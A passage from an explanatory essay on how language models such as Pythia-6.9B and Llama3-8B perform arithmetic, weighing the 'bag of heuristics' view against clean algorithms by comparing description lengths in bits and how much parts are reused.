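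The addition heuristics in Pythia-6.9B developed steadily during training, with no sign of a jump. Even a jump would separate only the earlier and later states of one network, so it wouldn't show where to draw the line between 256 bits and 5 million bits for a different network.

### Heuristics all the way up

Nikankin and colleagues place the mechanism they found "somewhere in the middle" between a robust algorithm and memorisation. Whether it is in the middle depends on how length is scaled. On a linear scale, the heuristics, at 128,000 bits, are only 2.5% of the way from the procedure's 1,000 bits to the table's 5 million. On a logarithmic scale they are 57% of the way, because going from 1,000 to 128,000 takes seven doublings and reaching 5 million takes a little over five more.

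They also argue that no heuristic for arithmetic is likely to generalise to all possible results. This is true of a single rule, but a set of heuristics, such as the remainder rules, can give the correct answer for every sum up to a limit.

The online essay *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* goes much further and proposes the "heuristics hypothesis". It defines a heuristic as a local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data, such as "if there are dog ears and a dog snout, raise the score of 'dog'". Under this hypothesis, later layers use the outputs of earlier heuristics, and networks generalise by combining heuristics in ways that did not occur in training. The author doesn't deny that networks search or plan, but thinks of search as built from heuristics. The essay also proposes, more tentatively, that learning more heuristics and how to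 combine them is enough to reach human-level AI and beyond.

By this definition, the digit-by-digit procedure is also a bag of heuristics, because each of its steps is a simple function. The author concedes that one can decompose almost anything this way if the bag can be as large as necessary, and that some versions of the hypothesis are therefore unfalsifiable. He or she also warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, which biases the evidence towards the hypothesis.

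The author argues in defence that people will be able to understand the decomposition, and that this claim could prove false. A critic replied in a comment that the claim doesn't follow from the rest of the hypothesis, since a computer isn't easy to understand even though its logic gates are. The critic suggested limits that would make the hypothesis testable, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five others.

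Such a limit turns the hypothesis into a claim about length. Suppose a network consists of a million heuristics with yes-or-no outputs, each of which reads four others. For each heuristic, identifying the four it reads takes 80 bits, and listing its output for each of the 16 possible combinations of their values takes 16 more. The whole list takes 96 million bits, about a three-hundredth of the size of Llama3-8B at 4 bits per weight. The essay's guess is between a thousand and a million heuristics for a single run, but a list that covers every input could be much longer.

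Another critic thinks that language models have both heuristics and fairly clean algorithms, citing tests in which GPT-4 decoded messages whose letters had all been shifted the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 did unusually well when the shift was 13, by far the most common in online text, as one would expect from heuristics learned from examples. It also did better on small shifts than on large ones, which is consistent with a procedure that moves each letter one place at a time and sometimes makes an error.

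The essay's author replied that heuristics could explain this too. The model might have a rule that turns b into a, another that turns c into b, and so on, with a limited ability to chain them. The author added that such a chain might fit the critic's definition of an algorithm, so by then they disagreed mostly about whether to call it one. Storing the one-letter shift for all 26 letters takes about 122 bits, and repeating those rules handles every shift, whereas storing the results for all 25 shifts separately takes about 3,055 bits.

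A participant in an online discussion of lookup tables remarked that almost all real programs mix algorithm and lookup. The digit-by-digit procedure is the standard example of an algorithm, but a table of digit sums takes up 332 of its assumed 1,000 bits. The same participant thought that, for predicting what a system will do, it nearly always matters more which algorithm the system uses than whether it uses one.

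### One number or several

Two descriptions of equal length can behave very differently when the task grows. The 54 rules for comparing numbers and the digit-by-digit procedure for adding them both take about 1,000 bits. For numbers with one more digit, the comparison needs 18 new rules, while the adding procedure needs nothing. Researchers could therefore report how general the parts of a description are, and how often the network reuses them, as well as the total length. For three-digit addition, the methods compare as follows:

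| Method | Length in bits | Share of sums that use a given part | New parts for a fourth digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-output table | 11 million | 0.0001% | 99 million |
| Ranges and last digits | 12,000 | up to 1% | 1,800 |
| Remainders | 8,320 | 0.8% to 25% | 169 |
| Digit-by-digit procedure | 1,000 | 3% for each digit sum | none |

The columns don't always agree. Some of the remainder rules apply to far more sums than any entry in the procedure's table of digit sums, but the procedure uses each entry for units, tens and hundreds, and can keep using it for longer numbers.

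Reuse across tasks is another measure. In Llama3-8B, the same three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number for all four arithmetic operations. The neurons overlap less. Nikankin and colleagues report that for two operations, the neurons important to both make up 54% of those important to either. With 3,200 neurons per operation, that means about 2,240 shared neurons, or 70% of each set. (This doesn't fit their statement that roughly 45% of each operation's neurons are unique to it, which seems to give the share of the combined set outside the overlap.) Four separate lists of heuristics would therefore describe many neurons more than once.

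Someone who needs a single number, for example to estimate how long it would take to check a network, can still use the total length of the written-out description. Reuse already shortens this total, because a part that serves many inputs or several operations has to be written only once.
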